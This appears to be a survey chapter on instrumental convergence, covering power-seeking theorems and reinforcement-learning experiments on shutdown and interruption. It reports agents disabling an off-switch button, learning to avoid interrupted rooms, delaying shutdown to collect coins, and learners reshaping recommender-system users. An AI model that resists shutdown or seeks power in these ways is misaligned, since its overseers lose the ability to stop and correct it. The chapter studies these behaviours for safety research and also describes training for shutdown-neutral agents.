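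## Proofs for wider classes of agents and situations

No real system finds the optimal policy in a complicated world, and few real situations have the symmetries that the theorem on optimal policies needs. Later proofs loosen both requirements. Some keep the method of rearranging rewards but apply it to cruder ways of choosing, or only to goals that fit an agent's training. Others replace the Markov decision process with decision trees or one-off choices, in which the agent can value final outcomes in any way.

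### Retargetable decision procedures

Suppose Pac-Man stands at a fork. Going left ends the game at a ghost, and going right leads to a choice between a cherry and an apple. A decision procedure takes three numbers, one for each outcome, and picks an outcome, perhaps with some randomness. Changing the numbers may change what it picks.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some fixed rearrangement of its numbers turns every case where it favours A into a case where it favours B. Suppose A contains only the ghost, and B contains the cherry and the apple. A procedure that picks the outcome with the highest number is retargetable from A to B, because whenever the ghost has the highest number, swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's makes the procedure pick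 the cherry. Swapping the ghost's number with the apple's also works, and the two swaps never produce the same list, so the procedure is retargetable in two ways.

If a procedure is retargetable in n ways, then at least n times as many arrangements of any list favour B as favour A. Write p(X | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in X given the numbers θ, and let θ′ range over the rearrangements of θ. Then:

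#{θ′ : p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′)} ≥ n × #{θ′ : p(B | θ′) < p(A | θ′)}

The proof extends the matching argument for optimal policies by using n swaps instead of one. Each arrangement that favours A yields n arrangements that favour B, and no two of these are the same.

The next table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under each arrangement of the numbers 10, 5 and 0. One procedure maximises, one minimises, and one *satisfices*, which here means choosing at random among all outcomes worth at least 3.

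| Cherry, apple, ghost | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The satisficer never favours the ghost, but in four of the six arrangements it is as likely to pick the ghost as a fruit. Such ties are not counted in the theorem, so "most" can mean a minority of all the arrangements.

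Other procedures that qualify include one that draws a few options at random and takes the best, and a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the top fraction of its options. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options. The result applies only if swapping outcomes can match A with n separate parts of B while leaving the whole menu unchanged.

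All three columns of the table average two thirds because each procedure responds only to the numbers. Over the six arrangements, every outcome gets every number equally often, so each procedure picks each outcome a third of the time, and two of the three outcomes are fruits. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side, given that the procedure treats them alike. Even a procedure that ignores the numbers and picks an outcome at random is retargetable, so retargetability is a much weaker condition than goal-directedness. For a random picker, the theorem means only that a random choice is more likely to land in a larger set.

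A procedure is not retargetable if it heads for the ghost whatever its numbers are. A delivery robot that follows a fixed timetable is not retargetable either, because changing the goal in its file doesn't change what it does.

The result also depends on whether a procedure assigns its numbers to moves or to final outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a game with five possible first moves, only one of which avoids death. Most arrangements of the numbers favour one of the four fatal moves if the numbers are assigned to moves, but favour the move that keeps the player alive if they are assigned to final outcomes. So the theorem predicts survival only for systems that choose by consequences, a condition the informal argument also required.

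### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply the theorem to *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. They determine whether an agent will leave the first room within 1,000 steps by counting, without training any agents.

Suppose first that the reward depends only on the final screen and that any screen can have any reward. An agent that leaves the room can reach far more final screens than one that stays, since it can end up in other places, with other items and other scores. If it can reach n times as many, then at least n times as many arrangements of the rewards favour leaving as favour staying.

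Real reward functions are simpler than that, so the next version gives each kind of item a fixed value. An agent that stays can finish with the key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, among other things. Swapping the key's value with that of any of the other three items can turn an arrangement of values that favours staying into one that favours leaving, so for reward maximisers at least three times as many arrangements favour leaving as staying.

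Both versions assume an agent that can find the best final screen. For a reinforcement learner, the procedure is the whole training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever values the items have, so changing those values cannot retarget it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that solved the game, probably explores well enough to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because being usable for many tasks is part of what makes an algorithm good.

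One simple learner that has been checked in detail has 100 trials in which to try five moves. It mostly repeats the best move it has found so far and occasionally tries another. If it explores on 10% of trials, the chance that it never tries the best move is at most 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. It therefore behaves much like a maximiser, and can be retargeted in four ways, from any one move to each of the other four.

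The idea that better training is more retargetable seems plausible, and it fits the earlier point that a learner can't protect an off-switch if it never discovers how. But Turner and Tadepalli also predict that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function. This prediction assumes that different reward functions would train different internal goals into the agent, which Turner and Tadepalli label as speculation. Developers also don't pick a setting at random, and Thorstad expects many of the objections to the original theorem to apply to its extensions.

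### Goals that fit the training

Training rules out many goals, so a count over every possible goal may be misleading. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the remaining goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the training reward. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions were optimal in all the states it visited during training. In CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end.

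They then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. The key assumption is that the agent can't reach any state from training from there. Rearranging the rewards of the unvisited states then doesn't change how well a goal fits the training, so the rearranged goal is still in the set.

For example, suppose the robot can shut down or go to any of three rooms and stay there. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a room that gives a reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. Shutdown gives its reward only once, since the episode then ends. If that reward is 12 and each room gives 1 per step, the robot shuts down. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and any one room makes that room worth 120 and shutdown worth 1, so the robot stays on. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore corresponds to three that favour staying on, and at least three quarters of the goals formed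 by rearranging the same set of rewards avoid shutdown.

In general, the fraction is at least n/(n + 1), where n is the number of reachable states that the agent can keep returning to and whose total discounted number of visits is above 1. More states qualify as γ approaches 1. Krakovna and Kramar turn the fraction into a prediction by assuming that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set.

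The result is stronger because shutdown gives its reward only once. If the shutdown reward in the example were 5, the robot would still stay on, even though that is five times the reward for spending a step in a room. Turner and colleagues' off state, by contrast, gave its reward at every step forever. The proof also requires that rewards are never negative, because a robot that loses a point for every step it stays on has good reason to shut down.

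The assumption of a random pick is harder to accept. The CoinRun agents learned a goal based on features that the old and new levels shared, and the rewards for such a goal can't be shuffled freely among new states. The theorem probably describes cases where training has taught the agent nothing relevant about shutdown. Developers could change this by including shutdown in training, although the agent might still encounter a new kind of shutdown.

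*The Veto Variable* similarly says that the proof moves the idealisation from optimality to compatibility with training "rather than discharging it". *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent that does not resist shutdown and examines how fragile that behaviour is, modelling shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave.

### Decision trees and random goals

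All the theorems about Markov decision processes assume that an agent adds up rewards over time. This suits reinforcement learning, but an agent might care only about the final outcome, or about the whole sequence of events. Tarsney therefore uses decision trees, in which each branching point is either a choice by the agent or a chance event with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility.

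Suppose a robot will deliver exactly one load today, either medicine, letters or food. A *lottery* is a list of probabilities for these three outcomes. At each point in the tree, every strategy the robot could follow from there gives a lottery. When the robot chooses between two branches, it compares the best lottery available on each.

Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution is *symmetric*, meaning that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is. It is *regular*, meaning that it doesn't exclude any region of possible utility functions. And with probability 1 the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, since it would then have no goals. Utilities don't have to be independent or uniformly distributed.

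Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence. Suppose a ranking puts one branch above another. The ranking is:

- *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher branch as the lower one;
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher branch;
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the higher branch with probability 1.

The relevant condition must hold for every pair of branches that the ranking compares, and for every distribution that meets the requirements.

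### Four definitions of power

Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries. "Wide range" can be defined precisely in several ways, and agents choose power more reliably under some of these definitions than others.

| Definition | One branch gives more power than another if | Strongest sense of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other's lotteries and some extra ones | Strict |
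| Interiority | It offers all the other's lotteries and every small change to them | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It meets the test for inclusion after a relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | It meets the test for interiority after a relabelling of the outcomes | Strict |

A robot that can deliver medicine or letters gains power by inclusion when it also becomes able to deliver food. It is never worse off, because it can still do everything it could before. But it is better off only if its goal ranks delivering food highest, so it is not guaranteed to choose a branch with the extra option over an otherwise equal one.

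Interiority requires an improvement in every direction. Suppose a robot with a weak motor can give whichever load it chooses a probability of 0.5, with 0.25 for each of the other two. A better motor raises the first figure to 0.8 and lowers the others to 0.1. Any robot that isn't indifferent between the loads prefers the better motor, because it can shift some probability from a load it likes less to one it likes more. If the robot's utilities are 1 for medicine, 0.2 for letters and 0 for food, the better motor raises its expected utility from 0.55 to 0.82, so it would accept a risk of almost a third of ending up with food to get that motor.

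The first two definitions can compare options only when one branch keeps everything the other offers. Relabelling removes this restriction. Under permuted inclusion, a choice between letters and food gives more power than the certainty of medicine, even though the two branches share no outcomes. But the guarantee is weaker, as Tarsney shows with the following choice.

| Option | Medicine | Letters | Food |
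|---|---|---|---|
| Up | ½ | ⅓ | ⅙ |
| Down, first lottery | ⅓ | ½ | ⅙ |
| Down, second lottery | ⅙ | ⅔ | ⅙ |

Going down gives the robot more power because the lower branch has a copy of the upper branch's lottery with medicine and letters swapped, plus an extra lottery. But a random agent is equally likely to go up or down. The robot goes up if it prefers medicine to letters and down if it prefers letters, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't help robots that want medicine.

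Tarsney argues that the first two definitions cover several items on the traditional lists. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery left. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it more power. This condition fails for a robot whose faster replacement arrives only after it switches off, because staying on and doing nothing won't bring the replacement. Free information never reduces an agent's set of lotteries, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Money and energy fit interiority if they help with every possible outcome, which Tarsney concedes is an idealisation.

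These results are close to true by definition, and Tarsney more or less admits this by calling the proofs elementary. They are still useful because they show exactly when the informal argument holds. But most real choices close off some options and open others, and the first two definitions usually don't rank such choices.

### No complete ranking by power

Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of options and predict which of the two a random agent would probably choose.

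The delivery robot can choose between two branches. On the *veto* branch, it can rule out one of three loads, leaving each of the others with a probability of ½. On the *boost* branch, it can favour one load, giving it a probability of ⅗ and each of the others ⅕. One kind of robot assigns utility 1 to two of the loads and 0 to the third. Another kind assigns utility 1 to one load and 0 to the other two.

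| Robot | Veto | Boost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased (1, 1, 0) | ½ + ½ = 1 | ⅗ + ⅕ = 0.8 | Veto |
| Hard to please (1, 0, 0) | ½ = 0.5 | ⅗ = 0.6 | Boost |

Someone ignorant of a robot's goals may not know how many loads it likes, as well as which ones. One symmetric distribution produces almost only easily pleased robots, each of which dislikes one load that is equally likely to be any of them. Another produces almost only hard-to-please robots. Both distributions are regular if they give every other utility function a small probability. A random robot will almost certainly choose the veto under the first distribution and the boost under the second. Ranking the veto higher therefore fails for the second distribution, ranking the boost higher fails for the first, and ranking them as equal fails for both.

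One natural measure of power is the highest probability the agent can give an event, such as "medicine or letters", averaged over all possible events. With three outcomes there are eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one. The average is 5.5/8, or about 0.69, for the veto and 5.2/8, or 0.65, for the boost. The veto gives more power by this measure, but the hard-to-please robot still chooses the boost.

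In this example, the robot takes the veto exactly when the utility of its middle-ranked load is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, that happens two thirds of the time. We can therefore make a prediction if we know enough about the distribution, but we can't learn that from the word "power".

### Why near-absolute power is different

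*Absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that has it can get its favourite outcome, whatever that is, so no alternative has a higher expected utility. This is true whether the agent is easy or hard to please. Expected utility changes gradually as probabilities change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

Suppose the robot gets a third branch that lets it give any one load a probability of 0.98 and each of the others 0.01. The hard-to-please robot expects 0.98, far more than the 0.6 from the boost. The easily pleased robot expects 0.99, more than the 0.8 from the boost but slightly less than the 1 from the veto. Near-absolute power is therefore attractive to both, but an agent that can already count on an excellent result has little to gain from it. Tarsney makes the same exception and adds that the downsides of seeking power might also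 be too great.

The instrumental convergence thesis may be of fairly little use for predicting what future AI systems will do if many agents compete, none can hope for near-absolute power, and trying to get it is risky.

Under Tarsney's definitions, one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it, each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, but Tarsney leaves open when an agent would gain by disempowering others. The model also leaves out agents that object to seeking power as such. If such objections are possible, no form of convergence can be absolute. Tarsney suggests that the weaker forms might survive, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect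 an aversion to power than an attraction to it.

### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. The agent assigns a number to every way the world could turn out. These numbers are drawn independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same expected value.

The main difference from Tarsney is what counts as an outcome. In what Gallow calls a *grand world* decision, the description of an outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about. "Five boxes delivered after locking the cover" and "five boxes delivered with the cover open" are different outcomes, and the agent may value them differently. Gallow thinks this is the right way to model real decisions. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of π might not want to take a break to seize resources, even if those resources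 would let it calculate more digits later.

In a grand world decision, no outcome can result from two different acts. One act's lotteries therefore never include another's, and Tarsney's first two definitions of power don't apply. Gallow proves that for any two acts, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either one. With n acts, the agent chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so each of three acts has at least a 25% chance.

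Some biases remain when a decision has more than two acts or several stages. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the random desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's possible expected utilities is proportional to √ΣP(W)², where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. An act with one certain result has the widest spread, because averaging over several results tends to cancel out extreme values. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be either the best or the worst.

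The bias toward acts that leave less to chance can be small. Suppose one act has a guaranteed result and two others are fair coin flips, each between two different results. The agent chooses the guaranteed result about 37% of the time and each coin flip about 32%. The bias also gives little support to the traditional list of instrumental goals. An agent that improves its own intelligence, for example, could easily leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it would do afterwards.

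The agent's second bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make it choose a. If it keeps them, it gets whichever of two results is better by its present standards, whereas changing them gives it one fixed result. If the values of all three results are independent draws from the same distribution, the agent keeps its desires two thirds of the time. This supports goal preservation only for an agent that judges the future by its present desires, and in some decisions changing those desires is the best way to satisfy them.

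The third bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. For example, an agent might be offered ten prizes, one a day, in a game that ends when it takes one. It must take the last prize if it has refused the others. Only one of its ten possible plans is to take the first prize, so if it values the prizes independently, it waits on the first day nine times out of ten.

Gallow shows that this bias can lead an agent to risk its life, so it is not the same as a preference for power or survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and only one of them takes the safe option immediately. An agent that was equally likely to pick any plan and stick to it would have a 10 in 11 chance of playing the first round. The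 bias favours options that could lead to more choices, even if the agent may die before it can make them.

Gallow also points out that making an act more likely than its alternatives doesn't make it likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say either.

An online critic objects that comparing acts in pairs is the wrong test, because almost all of the best plans might begin with improving technology even if a random agent were equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair. In the game with ten prizes, for example, waiting is usually best although every prize is equally likely to be the favourite. The objection succeeds against any argument that relies on pairs alone, but Gallow's third bias already allows for it. The remaining disagreement is about whether technology and resources open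 up more plans than the alternatives do.

The stronger reason to resist Gallow's conclusion is that it assumes desires are independent. The delivery planner's goal list mentions only boxes, so the planner values delivering five boxes equally whether or not it locked the cover. If it values five boxes above three, it will lock the cover whenever that is the only way to deliver five. An agent with independent desires about every detail is as likely to prefer three boxes with the cover open to five with it locked as the reverse. Convergence depends on an agent valuing similar results similarly, however it gets them. A planner with a short goal list does this, while a person with scruples also cares how the results are achieved. A trained system could be closer to either.

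### What the proofs assume

Each proof gains generality about goals, agents or environments by being more restrictive elsewhere. The table below compares the proofs, including the two about optimal agents.

| Proof | Goals | Agent | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Utilities for the final states of regions, added together | Finds the best strategy | Separate regions that affect each other only through a shared stock of resources |
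| Turner and colleagues | A reward for each state, with results for most rearrangements | Finds an optimal policy | A Markov decision process in which one set of options contains a copy of another |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Any parameter whose entries one can rearrange | Any retargetable procedure, including a random one | Enough outcomes on one side to match the other side n times, with no need for Markov structure |
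| Krakovna and Kramar | Non-negative rewards that fit the training, with one picked at random | Acts optimally for the goal it learned and counts later rewards heavily | A finite Markov decision process, with a new state from which no training state is reachable |
| Tarsney | Any utilities for final outcomes, drawn from a symmetric and regular distribution | Maximises expected utility and expects its goals to stay the same | Any finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes, but a prediction only where a definition of power ranks the options |
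| Gallow | Independent desires about every way the world could turn out, including the agent's own acts | Maximises expected utility, and in longer decisions either sticks to a plan or anticipates its later choices | Any one-off decision, and particular examples of longer ones |

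## Experiments with reinforcement learners

Experiments can check what training produces, which the proofs have to assume. Reinforcement learners are in one way a cleaner test than language models. A language model that resists being switched off may be imitating the people and fictional robots in its training text. A reinforcement learner trained from scratch has no such text to imitate, and it usually starts by acting more or less at random. If it ends up disabling an off-switch, the cause must lie in the reward, the environment or the learning rule, and an experimenter can change each of these separately.

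The informal argument for instrumental convergence is based on a system's goal, its model of the world and the actions open to it, and mostly leaves out how the system learns. But two learners with the same reward in the same environment can end up treating an off-switch differently because they learn from interruptions in different ways.

### Two ways to learn from an interruption

Training an agent not to avoid its kill switch is harder than installing the switch, which is "no technical challenge" according to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interventions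 reduce the robot's reward for working outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody meant to change its task.

Whether it does depends on how it learns. Many learners keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After every step, the learner moves one entry part of the way towards a new estimate. In the two rules below, α sets the size of that adjustment, r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state.

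Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent takes next. Q-learning instead uses whichever next action has the highest entry, even if the agent takes a different one.

An example adapted from Orseau and Armstrong shows why this matters. A robot in the front room can stay there for a reward of 0.9 or go to the back room for a reward of 1. In the back room it can work for 1 or stop for 0, and either way it then returns to the front. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, always going and working is worth 2, while always staying is worth 1.8. Suppose two robots, one using each rule, have learned this. An operator then starts forcing them to stop on half of their visits to the back room.

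At this point both tables give working in the back room a value of 2 and stopping there a value of 1. The Q-learning robot's new estimate for going is always 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because working is still the best action in the back room. The Sarsa robot's new estimate is 2 when it works but 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 when the operator stops it, so its value for going drifts towards 1.75. Its value for staying is 1.9, so it starts to stay. Once the values settle at 1.7 for going and 1.8 for staying, the Sarsa robot keeps out of the room where the operator interrupts it, apart from occasional exploration.

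Both robots have the same reward function, so the difference comes entirely from the learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as an agent that will never be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under standard conditions and that Sarsa doesn't. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. When the operator overrides the agent, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. In the example, the estimate for going then returns to 2.

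The result requires interruptions to be random, and their probability can approach 1 only slowly, because the agent must still get to try every action in every state. Interruptions must also take the form of forced actions. If an interruption sent the robot to an "off" state with no further reward, that state's highest Q-value would be 0, and Q-learning would lower the values of the actions that led there. The theorem therefore covers an operator who briefly takes control, but not a permanent shutdown that the learner experiences as part of its environment.

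Orseau and Armstrong also offer a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. They show that even an idealised agent, one that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible. Great ability therefore need not bring resistance to interruption. But this agent is interruptible because it acts as if each interruption were the last, which is odd for a very capable system and would also be inconvenient. If an operator stops a robot at 2 a.m. every night, we would like the robot to finish carrying its load first, and Orseau and Armstrong say that this may need a completely different solution.

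### The off-switch grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of whether an agent learns to prevent its own interruption. The agent moves one square at a time through a small warehouse, losing a point for every step and gaining 50 for reaching the goal. The only route to the goal passes through a square where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends. Episodes last at most 100 steps. A button off the direct route disables the interruption.

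*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same grid to test language-model agents and gives the length of each route. The figures for interrupted episodes and the averages follow from the rules.

| Route | Steps to the goal | Total reward if not interrupted | Total reward if interrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| By way of the button | 12 | 38 | Cannot happen | 38 |

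An agent that maximises reward will therefore press the button, and would do so at any chance of interruption above about 3%. The designers wanted it to take the direct route and accept the risk. They scored it with a separate measure, hidden from the agent, that counts only uninterrupted episodes. In those episodes, the direct route is better by 4.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of learner, each with a small neural network, for a million steps each. Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning. A2C is a policy gradient method, which directly adjusts the policy to make actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. The researchers ran 20 copies and discarded the worst quarter, since A2C in particular was unstable. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicted.

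Rainbow's indifference to interruptions depended on which action it recorded. When an interruption overrides an agent's choice to go left, the environment moves the agent up instead. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow recorded "up", the action that really happened. If it had recorded "left", it would presumably have learned that going left often fails, and the interruptions would have affected its estimates.

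A2C and Rainbow differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the learning rule alone was responsible. Leike and colleagues came closer to isolating the learning rule in another grid, where they ran Rainbow with its usual Q-learning update and again with a Sarsa update. On the way to a gold coin worth 50 points, the agent can drink whisky for 5 points, after which 90% of its moves are random. The usual version drank the whisky, while the Sarsa version learned to walk around it. Q-learning values the position after the drink as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, whereas Sarsa takes the random moves into account.

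This makes Q-learning look less like a safety feature, because the same property of its learning rule that stops it from guarding against interruptions also stops it from protecting its own ability to act. On the usual account, staying in operation and staying competent are both convergent goals.

These results date from 2017, but researchers still use the grids. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) rebuilt two of them, changing the off-switch grid so that interruptions no longer depend on what happened earlier in the episode. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the off-switch grid among its tests. But Q-learning's protection doesn't carry over to every training method. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*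 (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues say that the approach doesn't work with policy gradients. They add that it ensures only that an agent never earns reward for avoiding shutdown, so the agent could still generalise badly from its training and resist shutdown later.

### Keys that are no longer any use

The Keys and Chests agents of Langosco and colleagues hoarded keys they had no use for, which is an example of bad generalisation. It is hard to see the hoarding as a plan for opening chests, because agents occasionally tried to collect keys they already had, which could not have helped them. A corner of the screen shows the keys an agent is carrying, and on these occasions the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those pictures of keys while a chest was still unopened.

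This happens because the training reward hardly distinguishes an agent that values keys as well as chests from one that values only chests. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a newer version of the environment, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels. In these levels, the first agent will take the three keys, perhaps a little earlier than it should, and open three chests. The second will do nearly the same. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the first agent makes long detours for seven useless keys.

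Instrumental convergence and a learned preference for keys therefore predict different behaviour only once keys stop being useful. An agent that wants keys only to open chests should stop at three. The test for a convergent goal is to make the means useless and see whether the agent stops pursuing it. Agents that fail this test may be more troublesome than the thesis implies, because giving them everything they need for their task won't make them stop seeking more.

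Researchers dispute how far this extends to more capable systems. Thorstad accepts that a simple agent may come to value keys for their own sake, but argues that the range of such errors narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) provides some support for the claim about variety. It repeats the CoinRun experiment with the same result, but also finds that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere. To use that remedy, designers must know which two things their training has failed to separate. This is obvious in CoinRun, at least in hindsight, but it would be harder to notice that every training task had also rewarded, say, having plenty of money.

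### Tools in hide-and-seek

The key hoarders had only one kind of tool, with one use. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI gave their agents a wider choice of tools in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that either team could move or lock in place. The seekers had to stay put at the start while the hiders prepared. The hiders gained a point for each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither team was rewarded for touching objects.

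At first the teams just ran around. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers had learned to push ramps up to the shelters and climb in. After only another 10 million, the hiders started locking the ramps out of the way before the seekers could move. By about 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter.

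The hiders and seekers had opposite goals, but both learned to seek control of the same objects. This is a small but literal case of instrumental convergence, and it led the teams to compete. The hiders had no use for the ramps themselves, but locked them away to keep the seekers from using them. Turner and colleagues were unable to say formally when seeking power means taking it from others. In this experiment, it did as soon as one team's tools threatened the other team's goal.

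Competition seems to have driven much of this. When Baker and colleagues instead rewarded agents in a similar arena for reaching unfamiliar situations, those agents didn't learn to use the objects as purposefully. The competing agents had to discover each useful means by chance, and they needed tens of millions of games to respond to each new tactic.

### Learners that shape their own inputs

A recommender system can get more reward by changing its users, because what it shows them today influences who comes back tomorrow and what they will click on. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied whether a learner would exploit such influence when its designers had meant it to consider only the immediate reward.

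Their basic test is like a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its later self. One action gives more reward now, and the other increases the reward at the next step. Suppose a greedy action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while a patient one gives nothing but adds 3 to the next reward. A learner with γ = 0 ignores everything after the present step, so it should always be greedy. It will receive 1 per step, although it could receive 3 by always being patient.

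The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and occasionally replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. It ranks them by the reward they earned over many steps. A learner that happens to be patient does well by that measure, so the outer loop can favour patience even though each individual update ignores future reward. Learners trained this way sometimes failed the test by acting patiently, as did some that used Q-learning without an outer loop. In a simulated recommender system, learners with a strong outer loop improved their results partly by changing the population of users.

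Krueger and colleagues also fixed the problem by repeatedly moving the learners between several copies of the environment. Each learner then experienced the effects of another learner's actions, so it no longer benefited from being patient, and the learners passed the test.

In the delivery example, a planner with a short horizon left the off-switch alone. These experiments show that a designer can't guarantee a short horizon by setting γ to 0, because the process that selects among learners may have a longer one. The same could happen outside the laboratory if a company trains its recommender on immediate clicks but keeps whichever version has the best quarterly figures, since the company's choice between versions is then the outer loop.

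### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

In the experiments so far, convergent behaviour appeared or failed to appear as a side effect of training. Thornley and colleagues have instead tried to remove one such behaviour deliberately while keeping the agent good at its task.

The first experiment had no intervention. An agent in a small grid collects coins worth 1, 2 and 3. An episode lasts four steps, but stepping on a button adds four more, and the agent can reach the most valuable coin only in the longer episode. Ten agents trained to collect coins moved randomly at first, but learned to press the button almost every time and then take the most valuable coin. They were never rewarded for pressing the button or for running longer, but delaying shutdown helped them collect coins.

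The alternative builds on Thornley's argument that an agent can have gaps in its preferences, like someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a wedding album. The aim is an agent that prefers more coins to fewer when two histories are equally long, but has such a gap between any two histories of different lengths. Thornley (2025) proves in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that, given some further conditions, this agent will be *neutral*, meaning that it never gives anything up just to change how likely it is to be shut down at one time or another.

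To train this, the researchers run the agent through the same grid many times and reduce its reward for repeating an episode length. On run i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where N is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could have collected in a run of that length, and λ is a constant such as 0.9. Suppose there are two lengths and the first two runs were both long. On the third run, another long episode multiplies the reward by 0.9, and a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't tell which run it is on or what it chose before, so it can't take turns. The best it can do is choose each length half the time and then collect as much as possible.

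Two scores summarise the results. *Neutrality* measures how random the agent's choice of length is, from 0 if it always chooses the same length to 1 if it chooses each of two lengths equally often. *Usefulness* is the share of coins the agent collects out of those available at the length it has chosen.

The first study trained and tested its agents on the same grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others that had not appeared in training, even in rotated or mirrored form. They used A2C and PPO, another policy gradient method, with five copies of each agent.

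| Learner | Training | Tested on | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple table | Coins only | The training grid | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Simple table | Neutral | The training grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PPO | Coins only | New grids | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | Neutral | New grids | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Coins only | New grids | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C | Neutral | New grids | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The neutral agents were also more useful on new grids, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that random choices kept these agents from fitting the training grids too closely, since the agents trained only on coins did better on grids they had already seen.

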